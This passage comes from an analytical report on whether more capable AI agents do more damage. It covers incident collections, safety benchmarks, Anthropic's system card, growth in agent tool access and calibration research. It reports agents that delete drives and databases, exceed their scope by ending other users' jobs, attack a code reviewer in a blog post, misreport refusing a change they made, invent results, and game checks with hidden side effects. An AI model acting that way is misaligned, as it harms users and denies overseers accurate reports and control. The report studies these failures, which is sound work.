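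Cruise recalled the software on all 950 vehicles. It said the updated software would have kept the car still in the October accident. The update changed the part of the software that identifies a collision and chooses the response, so it could have worked by lowering *e*, lowering *s* or both.

### Collections of AI agent incidents

Investigations like these are rare for agents built on language models. Two of the main public records, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw heavily or entirely on news reports. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news coverage favors novel, emotional or deadly stories over technical ones. They found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected.

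The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's developers or users don't share, and for related behavior such as disobeying instructions. They searched the social network X for posts about AI that suggested deception, disobedience or shock and included an image or a link to a chat. The search returned about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model discarded about 95% of them. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more. Three-quarters scored exactly 5, only one scored 8 and none scored 9.

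To check the scoring, two people and several language models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 with their combined rating. Claude agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is reasonable for sorting posts but leaves many borderline cases in doubt.

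These scores don't measure damage. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had offered code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Several incidents with weaker evidence of scheming were far more costly:

- A user asked an agent to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs and client work.
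- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a few hundred dollars' worth.
- Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services by deleting an environment in order to rebuild it.

Other agents deleted companies' databases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say most of the harm in their collection was minor or easy to reverse. The gravest allegation, in a lawsuit that links a chatbot to a murder-suicide, concerns what the chatbot wrote to a user rather than actions it took. The researchers say limited capability may explain the deletions, the outage and the lost cryptocurrency better than scheming does. The agents may have misread their instructions or failed to predict the effects of their actions.

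Some of the most damaging incidents in a study of scheming were probably world-model errors, in which an agent failed to predict the effects of its actions. The researchers had tried to exclude mistakes. They instructed Claude to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which would score below 5, so the collection should underrepresent honest mistakes. However, only a handful of the 698 cases caused losses this large, and outsiders can't confirm what caused most of them.

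Shaffer Shane and colleagues also predict that the same tendencies will do much more harm as companies give agents access to finance, infrastructure and other important systems. This version of the claim about reach is plausible, but they can't test it with their data because they didn't compare agents with different levels of access.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits if customers think such accidents are common. Its count is evidence that agents can cause such damage, but not of how often they do or whether the damage is growing.

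### The missing denominator

None of these collections counts the times that agents worked without incident. A hundred accidents would be alarming if agents had completed a thousand tasks, but much less so if they had completed a billion. If *r* is the share of uncaught errors that someone reports and a collection then picks up, then

Recorded incidents = *n* × *e* × *a* × *r*

A rise in the count could come from any of these four terms. In *Scheming in the wild*, incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. If agents had made three times as many decisions by the end and people had reported errors 1.6 times as often, the count would have risen 4.8-fold even if agents were no more likely to go wrong.

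Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly allowed for changes in reporting. Posts that passed the first screening, whether or not their evidence was good, rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so growing discussion of AI explains only part of the increase. But these comparisons don't adjust for the growing use of agents, which can do things that chatbots can't. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and several new models from the largest AI companies came out during the study. The researchers acknowledge that wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could all have contributed.

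Selective reporting can also distort the average loss. Suppose that every month agents make 1,000 uncaught errors that cost $10 each and ten that cost $10,000 each. At first, users report half of the expensive errors but only 1% of the cheap ones. Later, as posting about agents becomes more common, they report 10% of the cheap ones.

| | All errors | Reported at first | Reported later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
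| Number per month | 1,010 | 15 | 105 |
| Average loss | $109 | $3,340 | $486 |

The number of reported incidents rises sevenfold and the average reported loss falls by 85%, although the agents haven't changed. If users later grew bored with small errors and stopped reporting them, the average reported loss would rise again.

Investigators examined the MCAS crashes and the Cruise accident closely because they ended badly. If a weaker program on another plane misread a sensor and nothing happened, nobody would write a long report about it. Cases like these therefore show that greater authority can turn a fault into a disaster, but not how often it does.

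Records of AI agents are also less reliable about causes. Crash investigators had flight recorders, and Exponent could go through the Cruise car's data frame by frame. The evidence for an agent's mistake is often a screenshot with an explanation from the user or the agent. One agent in the X collection told its user that it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". Language models can give convincing reasons for their actions whether or not those reasons are true, and they often agree when a user accuses them of something. The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, but it may not match the process that produced the action. To identify a false belief, investigators also need to know what information the agent had when it acted.

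Even mandatory reports can leave out the most important facts. Koopman notes that Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company included this in a report a month after the accident. A researcher who relied on the earlier reports would have recorded a collision caused by another driver and missed the Cruise car's error.

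### Data that could settle the question

Measuring damage per error requires a record of harmless errors as well as harmful ones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation of Cruise, comes closer to this than the collections of agent incidents. Cruise identified 2,759 relevant reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these recorded conflicts, or about 1 in 220, ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused an injury. If the share of conflicts ending in a collision rose while the cars encountered similar situations, that would suggest conflicts were becoming more dangerous, even before there were enough injuries to show a trend.

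An AI developer could collect similar data by checking a random sample of its agents' sessions instead of waiting for complaints. For each error, the auditors would record what the agent believed, whether anything stopped it and what damage resulted. If a check blocked the action, they could estimate the damage it prevented. They would also need to record the agent's permissions, because companies often upgrade an agent and give it more access at the same time. Comparing this year's losses with last year's can't alone separate the effects of the two changes.

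Two experiments could separate them. Giving the same agent different permissions on similar tasks would show how reach affects *s*. Giving older and newer agents the same permissions and similar tasks would show whether the newer ones make fewer errors or catch more of them. The tasks would need to be matched because people tend to give better agents harder work.

The samples would have to be large because serious errors are rare. If an older agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and a newer one does so in 2, auditors would need about 240,000 sessions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Probably only developers and their largest customers have that many. Anthropic has published rates of unwanted behavior, so such counting is possible.

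Average losses are even harder to estimate, because a few rare errors can account for nearly all the damage. If only one error in 10,000 causes a loss, a sample of 1,000 errors has a 90% chance of containing no losses, and auditors could easily conclude that the errors were harmless. It would help to simulate the rare errors on copies of real systems and to report the largest losses separately, along with the number of sessions that produced them.

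## Whether abler agents make fewer mistakes, and how much more they are trusted with

The error rate probably falls as agents improve, because an agent can't complete long and varied tasks while being wrong about most of its surroundings. Those who argue that capability increases damage usually assume that the rate stays the same. But even if it falls, people give better agents more access and watch them less closely, so the outcome depends on whether errors fall faster than trust grows.

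### The accuracy that long tasks require

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that does well on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. The theorem uses four quantities:

- *P*, the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state;
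- *P̂*, an estimate of *P* that an outsider can work out from the agent's choices alone;
- *d*, the depth: the largest number of subgoals in a row that the agent can handle;
- *f*, the shortfall: on every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *f* times that of the best possible agent.

The theorem is then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − *f*)))

A robot's choices can reveal its model of the world. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door by pushing it, and each push works 30% of the time. Someone offers it a choice between two goals for its next 100 pushes, which are to open the door at most *k* times or to open it more than *k* times. It must commit to one with its first action. A competent robot chooses "more than" if *k* is 10 and "at most" if *k* is 50. It switches at about 30, so an onlooker who tries every value of *k* can estimate the chance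 that a push works without looking inside the robot. A robot that acted as if the chance were 60% would choose the wrong goal for most values of *k* between 30 and 60, and would do much worse than the best possible robot.

The table gives the limit on the error for an agent with a shortfall of 10%.

| True chance of the outcome | Limit on the error at a depth of 101 | At a depth of 10,001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
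| 1 in 10 | 4.5 percentage points | 0.45 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.47 points | 0.047 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.047 points | 0.0047 points |

An agent that can handle longer tasks must be more accurate, which supports the view that abler agents hold fewer false beliefs. But the upper limit on its error falls slowly, by a factor of only about 3.2 when task depth increases tenfold. If an agent's error rate per decision fell no faster than that, a task ten times as long would contain about three times as many mistakes. Real agents may improve faster than the limit requires, and Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks more quickly for agents that nearly match the best possible one.

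An experiment also tested the result on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem allows large errors about rare events. In the last row of the table, the limit is larger than the true probability at both depths, so the agent could act as if the outcome were impossible. To rule that out for a 1-in-100,000 event, an agent with the same shortfall would need a depth of over 200,000. Rare outcomes may still account for most of the expected damage if they are severe enough.

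The assumptions leave other gaps. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. That last condition excludes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, including whether a database is live. It therefore covers the agent's beliefs about what actions do, but not its beliefs about the current state.

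In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that act partly at random. The version for partly random agents requires a shortfall below one half. Cifuentes also proved that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. The extension still assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible actions. When part of the environment is hidden, even an ideal agent is sometimes wrong about what it can't see.

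Unfamiliar settings are a further problem. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one, because it has to know what causes what. For example, an agent may know that new orders and log entries always appear together without knowing that the orders cause the log entries. This is enough while logging is on, but if an engineer turns it off, the agent may wrongly conclude from the lack of new entries that nobody is using the database.

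### How much less damage abler agents do

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured damage directly with a benchmark called AgentRelBench. Agents carried out 20 tasks in simulated business software for customer service and IT support. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its original contents and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the task. The result therefore doesn't depend on what the agent reports. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, Llama 3.3 70B reported that it had refused to make a forbidden change, but the database showed that the change had been made.

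Khurdi ran nine models a total of 2,128 times. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. The four most capable did damage on one task each, and the other four on two or three. The most capable models failed on a task where a change to a computer system needed a board's approval, so the agent should have stopped and waited. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of its 32 attempts and completed the other 27 correctly.

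No model did damage on every attempt at any task. A tester who ran Opus 4.6 once on the approval task would have an 84% chance of seeing no damage, and would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any. An operator could easily watch a few clean runs, conclude that the agent is safe and give it more access.

The drop from seven tasks to one suggests that more capable agents make fewer damaging mistakes, but Khurdi warns against concluding that capability was the cause. The models also came from different families, with different training data and safety training. The trend depends on the most and least capable models, since those in the middle did about equally well. Khurdi also designed the tasks to lead agents into doing damage, so the results don't show how often damage occurs in ordinary work.

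AgentRelBench provides little evidence about *s*, the loss per error. Its severity score depends on the type of change, not on how many records the agent changed. One run that wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases scored "low". Some of the damage may also have had causes other than false beliefs, because an agent can skip an approval it knows it needs.

Rabanser and colleagues also found a decline in harmful errors. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Their overall reliability score rose only slightly, mainly because agents still succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. That score leaves out safety, which improved more. On simulated customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.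 Calibration also improved noticeably. Headlines about stagnant reliability therefore understate progress on the errors that matter most here. However, another language model judged the violations and may have missed some.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated software projects, each containing a danger. In some, an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Others had no attacker, but the agent could take a risky shortcut, or the project's files contained a warning that made the user's request unsafe. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did something harmful, excluding runs where it did no harm only because it failed or refused without good reason.

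| Model | All tasks | Tasks with a risky shortcut | Tasks with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 78.6% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 77.3% | 67.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 73.4% | 64.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |

The tasks with a warning most resemble cases where an agent mistakes a live database for a disposable copy. Resetting a database is routine during development but disastrous in a live system, and the agent can tell which one it has only by reading the files. On these tasks, the largest Qwen model did no better than one with 1/44 as many parameters. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better, so something besides size probably helped, though the study can't show what. Hu and colleagues attributed 48% of all harmful runs to the model misunderstanding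 the task, about twice the share they attributed to it following planted instructions.

Excluding failed runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 79.6% of runs, compared with 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. The newer model also failed much less often, so the gap was wider across all runs, at about 69% compared with 54%. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets more done has more opportunities to do harm.

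Opus 4.6 did damage in about 2% of its AgentRelBench runs but caused harm in more than half of its counted SABER runs. The tests contain different traps and define harm differently, so neither figure is a general error rate for the model. Comparisons between models on the same test are more useful, and they show anything from a sevenfold improvement to almost none.

### Harm that doesn't stop the task

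Newer models can be very good at completing tasks and still cause harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 150 coding tasks. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% of all tasks they succeeded while also causing harm that nobody had asked for, which left only 37% completed without such harm.

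In one task, the user wanted a script that added the contents of one file to another and could be run several times without adding the same text again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file after copying it. The merged file was correct, so a user who checked only that file would have been satisfied.

The researchers built the benchmark by having a language model make small changes to ordinary coding tasks until a weaker agent completed the task and caused harm. They then kept the 150 best examples. The 58% is therefore much higher than the rate in everyday use. The newer model, Claude Opus 5, caused harm on 56% of the tasks, compared with 72% for Opus 4.8, a drop of less than a quarter.

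These results suggest that some false beliefs decline much more slowly than others. Training that rewards an agent for completing tasks tends to correct beliefs that make it fail. But an agent that wrongly assumes nobody needs the first file still passes the test, so its training gives it no reason to change that belief. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has the same gap in practice, because we can use it to infer what an agent knows about an outcome only from goals that depend on that outcome. An agent whose goals never depend on other people's files can be excellent at its job and still be wrong about how its actions affect those files.

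Correcting an agent's belief helps to show whether the belief caused the harm. *SEAM* (2026) did roughly this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents could recognize the danger only by combining information from the pages they visited. When one sentence in the user's instructions stated the danger, every general-purpose model in the main comparison carried out the harmful action in at most 22% of cases, and the best did so in about 1%. These models mostly avoided the harm once they knew about it, so much of the harm they did without the sentence probably came from mistaken beliefs. Two models specialized for computer use largely ignored the sentence and carried out the harmful action in 72% and 51% of cases.

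*SEAM* also tested five proprietary models, which did far less harm even without the hint. However, three of them did less harm partly because they didn't act. They completed only 24% to 66% of matching tasks that contained no danger, while the models in the main comparison completed at least 92%. Leaving work unfinished reduces damage even if the agent doesn't understand its surroundings any better.

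*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) examined why agents, including two of the most capable models available in late 2026, cause harm in household tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed to notice the hazard in 53% of the cases where it caused harm, compared with only 17% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In another 68% of its harmful cases, Fable noticed a danger and tried to avoid it but caused the harm anyway. For example, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", as if the danger were bumping into the child. The paper calls this an alignment failure, but in this report's terms it looks more like a world-model error, because the agent was trying to be careful and misunderstood the danger. These figures are shares of each model's harmful cases, so they don't show which model was safer overall.

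Agents can also fail to notice a danger that they would recognize if asked about it. Three other models, GPT-6 Luna, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, missed the hazard in 51% to 60% of their harmful cases. When asked only to judge the same instructions, they called more than 87% of them risky. More knowledge may therefore do little to lower *e* unless agents also get better at checking their surroundings before they act.

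### How people respond to a better agent

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes what happened when its own staff began using a more capable and more careful agent. In one simulated test, the agent had a difficult task, little time and nobody to ask, and the easiest solutions were destructive. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5% of the time, which Anthropic calls a significant improvement over all its previous models. In a second test, Anthropic restarted real coding sessions from just before an agent had done something destructive. Mythos Preview was less likely than Opus 4.6 to do so, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which sessions Anthropic used.

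Yet there were more incidents in actual use. Anthropic attributes this mainly to staff giving the model a wider range of work, with more tools and less supervision, as in its comparison of the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide.

In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation. The agent ended all similar evaluations on the server, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. If it thought its command would affect only one evaluation, it made a world-model error. Anthropic calls the action reckless but doesn't say what the agent believed. Either way, the same command would have done much less harm if the agent had had access only to that researcher's jobs.

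The system card supports the guide analogy less firmly than it first appears to. All the most severe incidents involved early versions of the model. Anthropic says these versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but elsewhere it attributes part of the rise in incidents to slightly worse behavior by early versions. It also doesn't say how much staff used each model or how closely they supervised it. If the error rate did fall, the number of incidents could have risen only if use grew enough to outweigh the fall or Anthropic got better at detecting incidents. Outsiders can't separate these effects without data on use and supervision.

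Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It had extended the agent's access partly on the basis of automated tests, which had trouble reproducing long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents occurred.

Suppose an operator accepts $10 of expected damage per decision and gives an agent as much access as that allows. If 1% of decisions end in an uncaught error, the operator can accept an average loss of $1,000 per error. If a better agent reduces the share to 0.1%, that limit rises to $10,000. Expected damage per decision stays at $10 because the extra access cancels the benefit of the agent's greater accuracy. Total damage then rises in proportion to the number of decisions.

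Damage per decision rises only if the operator accepts more risk or misjudges the agent. Operators may knowingly accept more risk because the work is worth more, as the guide's clients do. They may also misjudge an agent by looking only at whether it finishes its tasks. Suppose failed tasks become a tenth as common but harmful errors only half as common. An operator who responds by raising the stakes tenfold will have uncaught errors in 0.5% of decisions, at an average cost of $10,000 each. The expected damage per decision will be $50, five times what it was before.

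Chen and colleagues' results suggest that task completion can be a poor guide to harm. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum standards for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, with stricter standards for agents that act without approval. These standards would help only if the tests count harm to things outside the task and resemble the agent's real work. Anthropic urged the organizations that received Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

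### How quickly access has grown

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents by February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to software and data, and they come in packages called servers. Some tools only let an agent read or analyze information, while others let it act, for example by editing files, sending emails or controlling a web browser.

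Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, and downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools for acting rose from 27% to 65%. The share that went to general-purpose tools, which can operate a browser or a whole computer instead of one program, rose from 41% to 50%.

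Most tools that let agents act are for moderate-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Stein found few for high-stakes occupations, and those usually handle the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, can process images but not authorize prescriptions. The main exception was finance, where the number of servers with tools that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in about a year.

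These figures probably exaggerate how much a typical agent's reach grew. Anthropic released the protocol only in November 2024, so part of the increase came from developers adopting a new standard for things that agents could already do. A download also doesn't mean that an agent used the tool, and Stein notes that many downloads may be trials. But the count leaves out private tools, which may include some of the most powerful. The share of downloads that went to tools for acting is more informative than the totals, because the protocol's growing popularity doesn't by itself raise that share.

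The available measures of errors and reach compare as follows:

| Measure | Change | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with damage (Khurdi) | 7 times fewer | An 8-billion-parameter model and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Rate of harmful runs (Hu and colleagues) | 1.4 times lower | Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Rate of harm in completed tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 1.3 times lower | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 |
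| Share of tool downloads that let agents act (Stein) | 2.4 times higher | November 2024 and February 2026 |
| Servers with payment tools (Stein) | 34 times more | January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Length of task that agents finish half the time (METR's measure) | About 10 times longer | Each year |

The first three rows compare particular models on tests full of traps, while the rest describe what agents could do over time, so dividing one row by another would not give the change in damage. But if operators give agents the longest tasks they can handle, the number of decisions per task grows about tenfold a year. To keep uncaught errors per task from rising, *e* × *a* would also have to fall about tenfold a year. None of the tests showed an improvement that large, even between models separated by much more than a year's progress.

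The growth in task length is evidence that mistakes that ruin the task are becoming rarer. If the *p*ᵗ model of long tasks is roughly right, they have become rarer about as fast as tasks have lengthened. No comparable trend is available for mistakes that let the task succeed but damage something else, and the tests suggest that these are declining much more slowly. The case that damage is growing is therefore stronger for side effects than for failed work.

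There are no good public figures for two of the most important quantities, the average loss from an uncaught error and the change in supervision over time. No developer has published the first for successive agents, so nobody can say how fast *s* has grown. On the second, Stein cites a survey in which 68% of respondents who had deployed agents typically allowed them at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents under such limits have much less reach than their tools suggest, but a single survey can't show whether operators are loosening the limits as agents improve.

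## Calibration: acting only when sure enough

An agent can be wrong often and still do little damage if it knows which of its beliefs are doubtful and doesn't act on them. This is the strongest reply to the claim that the same errors do more damage as agents gain reach. A well-calibrated agent can require more certainty before it acts as the stakes rise. The uncaught share *a* then falls as *s* rises, even if *e* stays the same.

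### The confidence threshold

Suppose an action brings a gain of *G* if a belief is true and a loss of *L* if it is false, while doing nothing brings neither. If the agent's confidence in the belief is *p*, the action's expected value is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

For example, suppose deleting a disposable copy of a database saves $100 in storage fees. The table shows how sure the agent must be that it has found the copy, depending on what it would cost to delete the live database by mistake.

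| Cost of deleting the live database | *L*/*G* | Confidence needed | Expected damage at that confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10 | 90.9% | $90.91 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | $99.90 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 99.99% | $99.99 |

A mistake becomes a thousand times more costly, but the expected damage per action stays below $100 because the agent acts only when it expects to gain more than it loses.

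Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions. It is 99.95% sure of the facts in 900 of them and 80% sure in the other 100, and it is well calibrated in both groups. It will be wrong about 20 times on average, almost always in the doubtful group, so *e* is about 2%. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the agent acts only on the 900 decisions it is sure about, and *a* is also about 2%. It also misses 80 useful actions. If a mistake does more than about 2,000 times as much harm as a success does good, even 99.95% is too low, and the agent does nothing until it can find out more.

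### More options for a perfectly calibrated agent

Extra options can't lower the expected net value of a perfectly calibrated agent's choices, provided that *G* and *L* count everything that matters. An agent is perfectly calibrated here if its estimate of each option's value equals that option's true average value, given everything the agent has observed. Adding options can't lower the agent's highest estimate, and because its estimates are right on average, it can't lower the expected true value of the agent's choice either. Such an agent also avoids the optimizer's curse, because its estimates already allow for the chance that an option ranks first by luck.

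Gross damage can still grow. Suppose an agent has been earning $100 at a time from a safe task, and its operator adds an action that gains $20,000 if a belief is true and loses $1 million if it is false. The agent is 99% sure the belief is true, above the 98% threshold for acting. Taking the action raises its expected net value from $100 to $9,800, but also raises its expected damage from nothing to $10,000 and its worst case to $1 million. People who bear the losses and get none of the gains are worse off, even though the agent reasoned correctly.

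The agent also has to count other people's losses. If $900,000 of that $1 million falls on customers and the agent leaves it out, the threshold drops to 83%. An agent that is 90% sure would then act, even though the expected value with all losses counted is −$82,000. Harm that doesn't stop the task, as in Chen and colleagues' coding tests, is especially easy to leave out of *L*.

### Testing for rare errors

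High-stakes thresholds are hard to test. If an agent's true error rate is *q*, its chance of getting *n* cases in a row right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q*, testers need this chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/*q* cases without an error. The 90.9% threshold takes 32 cases, 99.9% takes about 3,000 and 99.99% takes about 30,000.

An agent that only just met the 99.99% standard would have a 95% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 30,000 cases. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 285,000.

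Testers can count only cases where the agent claimed that level of confidence and they can check whether it was right. If the agent is that confident in one decision out of ten, testers need about 300,000 decisions. This is feasible when a program can check the answer, such as whether a file is a copy, but not when experts have to investigate each case. A new model or set of tools may behave differently, so the old results may no longer apply.

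An agent can pass the test on average even if its errors are concentrated in the actions that matter most. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of each of 10,000 decisions and wrong about ten of them, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 9,900 of the decisions were routine edits with one error, and the other 100 were deletions with nine, the agent was right about only 91% of the deletions. An operator who relied on the overall figure would let the agent delete things it should have asked about.

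### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing teach models to guess when unsure. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the most influential tests to change the scoring, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

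If a wrong answer loses *k* points and a right one earns one point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With a one-point penalty, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. To reward a model for waiting until it is 99.9% sure, the penalty would have to be about 1,000 points, so a single wrong answer would cancel about 1,000 right ones.

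Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge released in October 2026, deducts one point for each wrong answer. The firm publishes each model's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. The table shows how often two leading models were wrong, calculated from these figures, and what they would score if the penalty were ten points.

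| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score with a ten-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about −150 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 13 |

Fable knew more than Carbon but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. When it couldn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate. If an agent acted on these answers, Fable would be the better choice only when mistakes did little harm. Fable might answer less often if told that a wrong answer would lose it ten points, but this test doesn't measure that.

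Newer models don't always hold back more when they are unsure. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on an earlier run of this test, but it also guessed more often, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

### How well calibrated models are

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Models could also predict which questions they would answer correctly.

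Models did much worse on harder questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asks 2,500 difficult academic questions and has models state their confidence in each answer. The first models tested got fewer than 10% right, and the typical gap between their confidence and their accuracy was over 80 percentage points. By August 2025, the top-scoring model got 25% right with a gap of 50 points, and the smallest gap for any model was 34 points. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat because Scale AI accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favored questions to which models gave wrong answers with high confidence.

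*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) also suggests that calibration depends on difficulty. It found that models were overconfident on average, and most of all on hard questions, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were usually better calibrated, and two beat a human tester. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

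Agents need to judge their own work as well as facts, and they have been much too optimistic about their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs, then gave each finished repair to the same model and asked for the probability that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting.

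Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded problems that were unclear or already solved and had it attempt the remaining 87. It solved nine, which is impressive but far fewer than the 54 its estimates implied.

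| Model | Task | Average prediction | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repair | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 61% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Command-line tasks | about 80% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | about 86% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open problems in geometry | 62% | 10% |

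GLM-5.2, the most capable model that Suvarna and colleagues tested, was also the least overconfident, which is some evidence that calibration improves with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra is even more capable and was overconfident by 51 points, but it had a much harder task. It also picked the problems itself, so it probably tended to pick ones it had overrated, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

High confidence was still informative. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 24% of the problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with 7% of the rest. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but too high to treat as a probability.

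Developers can correct overconfidence by comparing past predictions with results. When Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 Codex, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell to about one percentage point. But its original predictions barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones, so the corrected ones would probably cluster around its overall success rate of 35%. An agent that gives every task a 35% chance of success is well calibrated on average, but it would never act if acting required high confidence. To be both safe and useful, an agent has to distinguish its nearly certain beliefs from the rest.

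These tests don't measure much of what the threshold rule requires. An agent can be overconfident about finishing a job but well calibrated about whether a database is live. The tests are also too small to check whether very high confidence is justified. Even if a model had been 99.9% sure of all 2,500 answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* and got every one right, that would be too few answers to confirm that it is right 99.9% of the time when it is that confident.

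### Whether agents stop or ask

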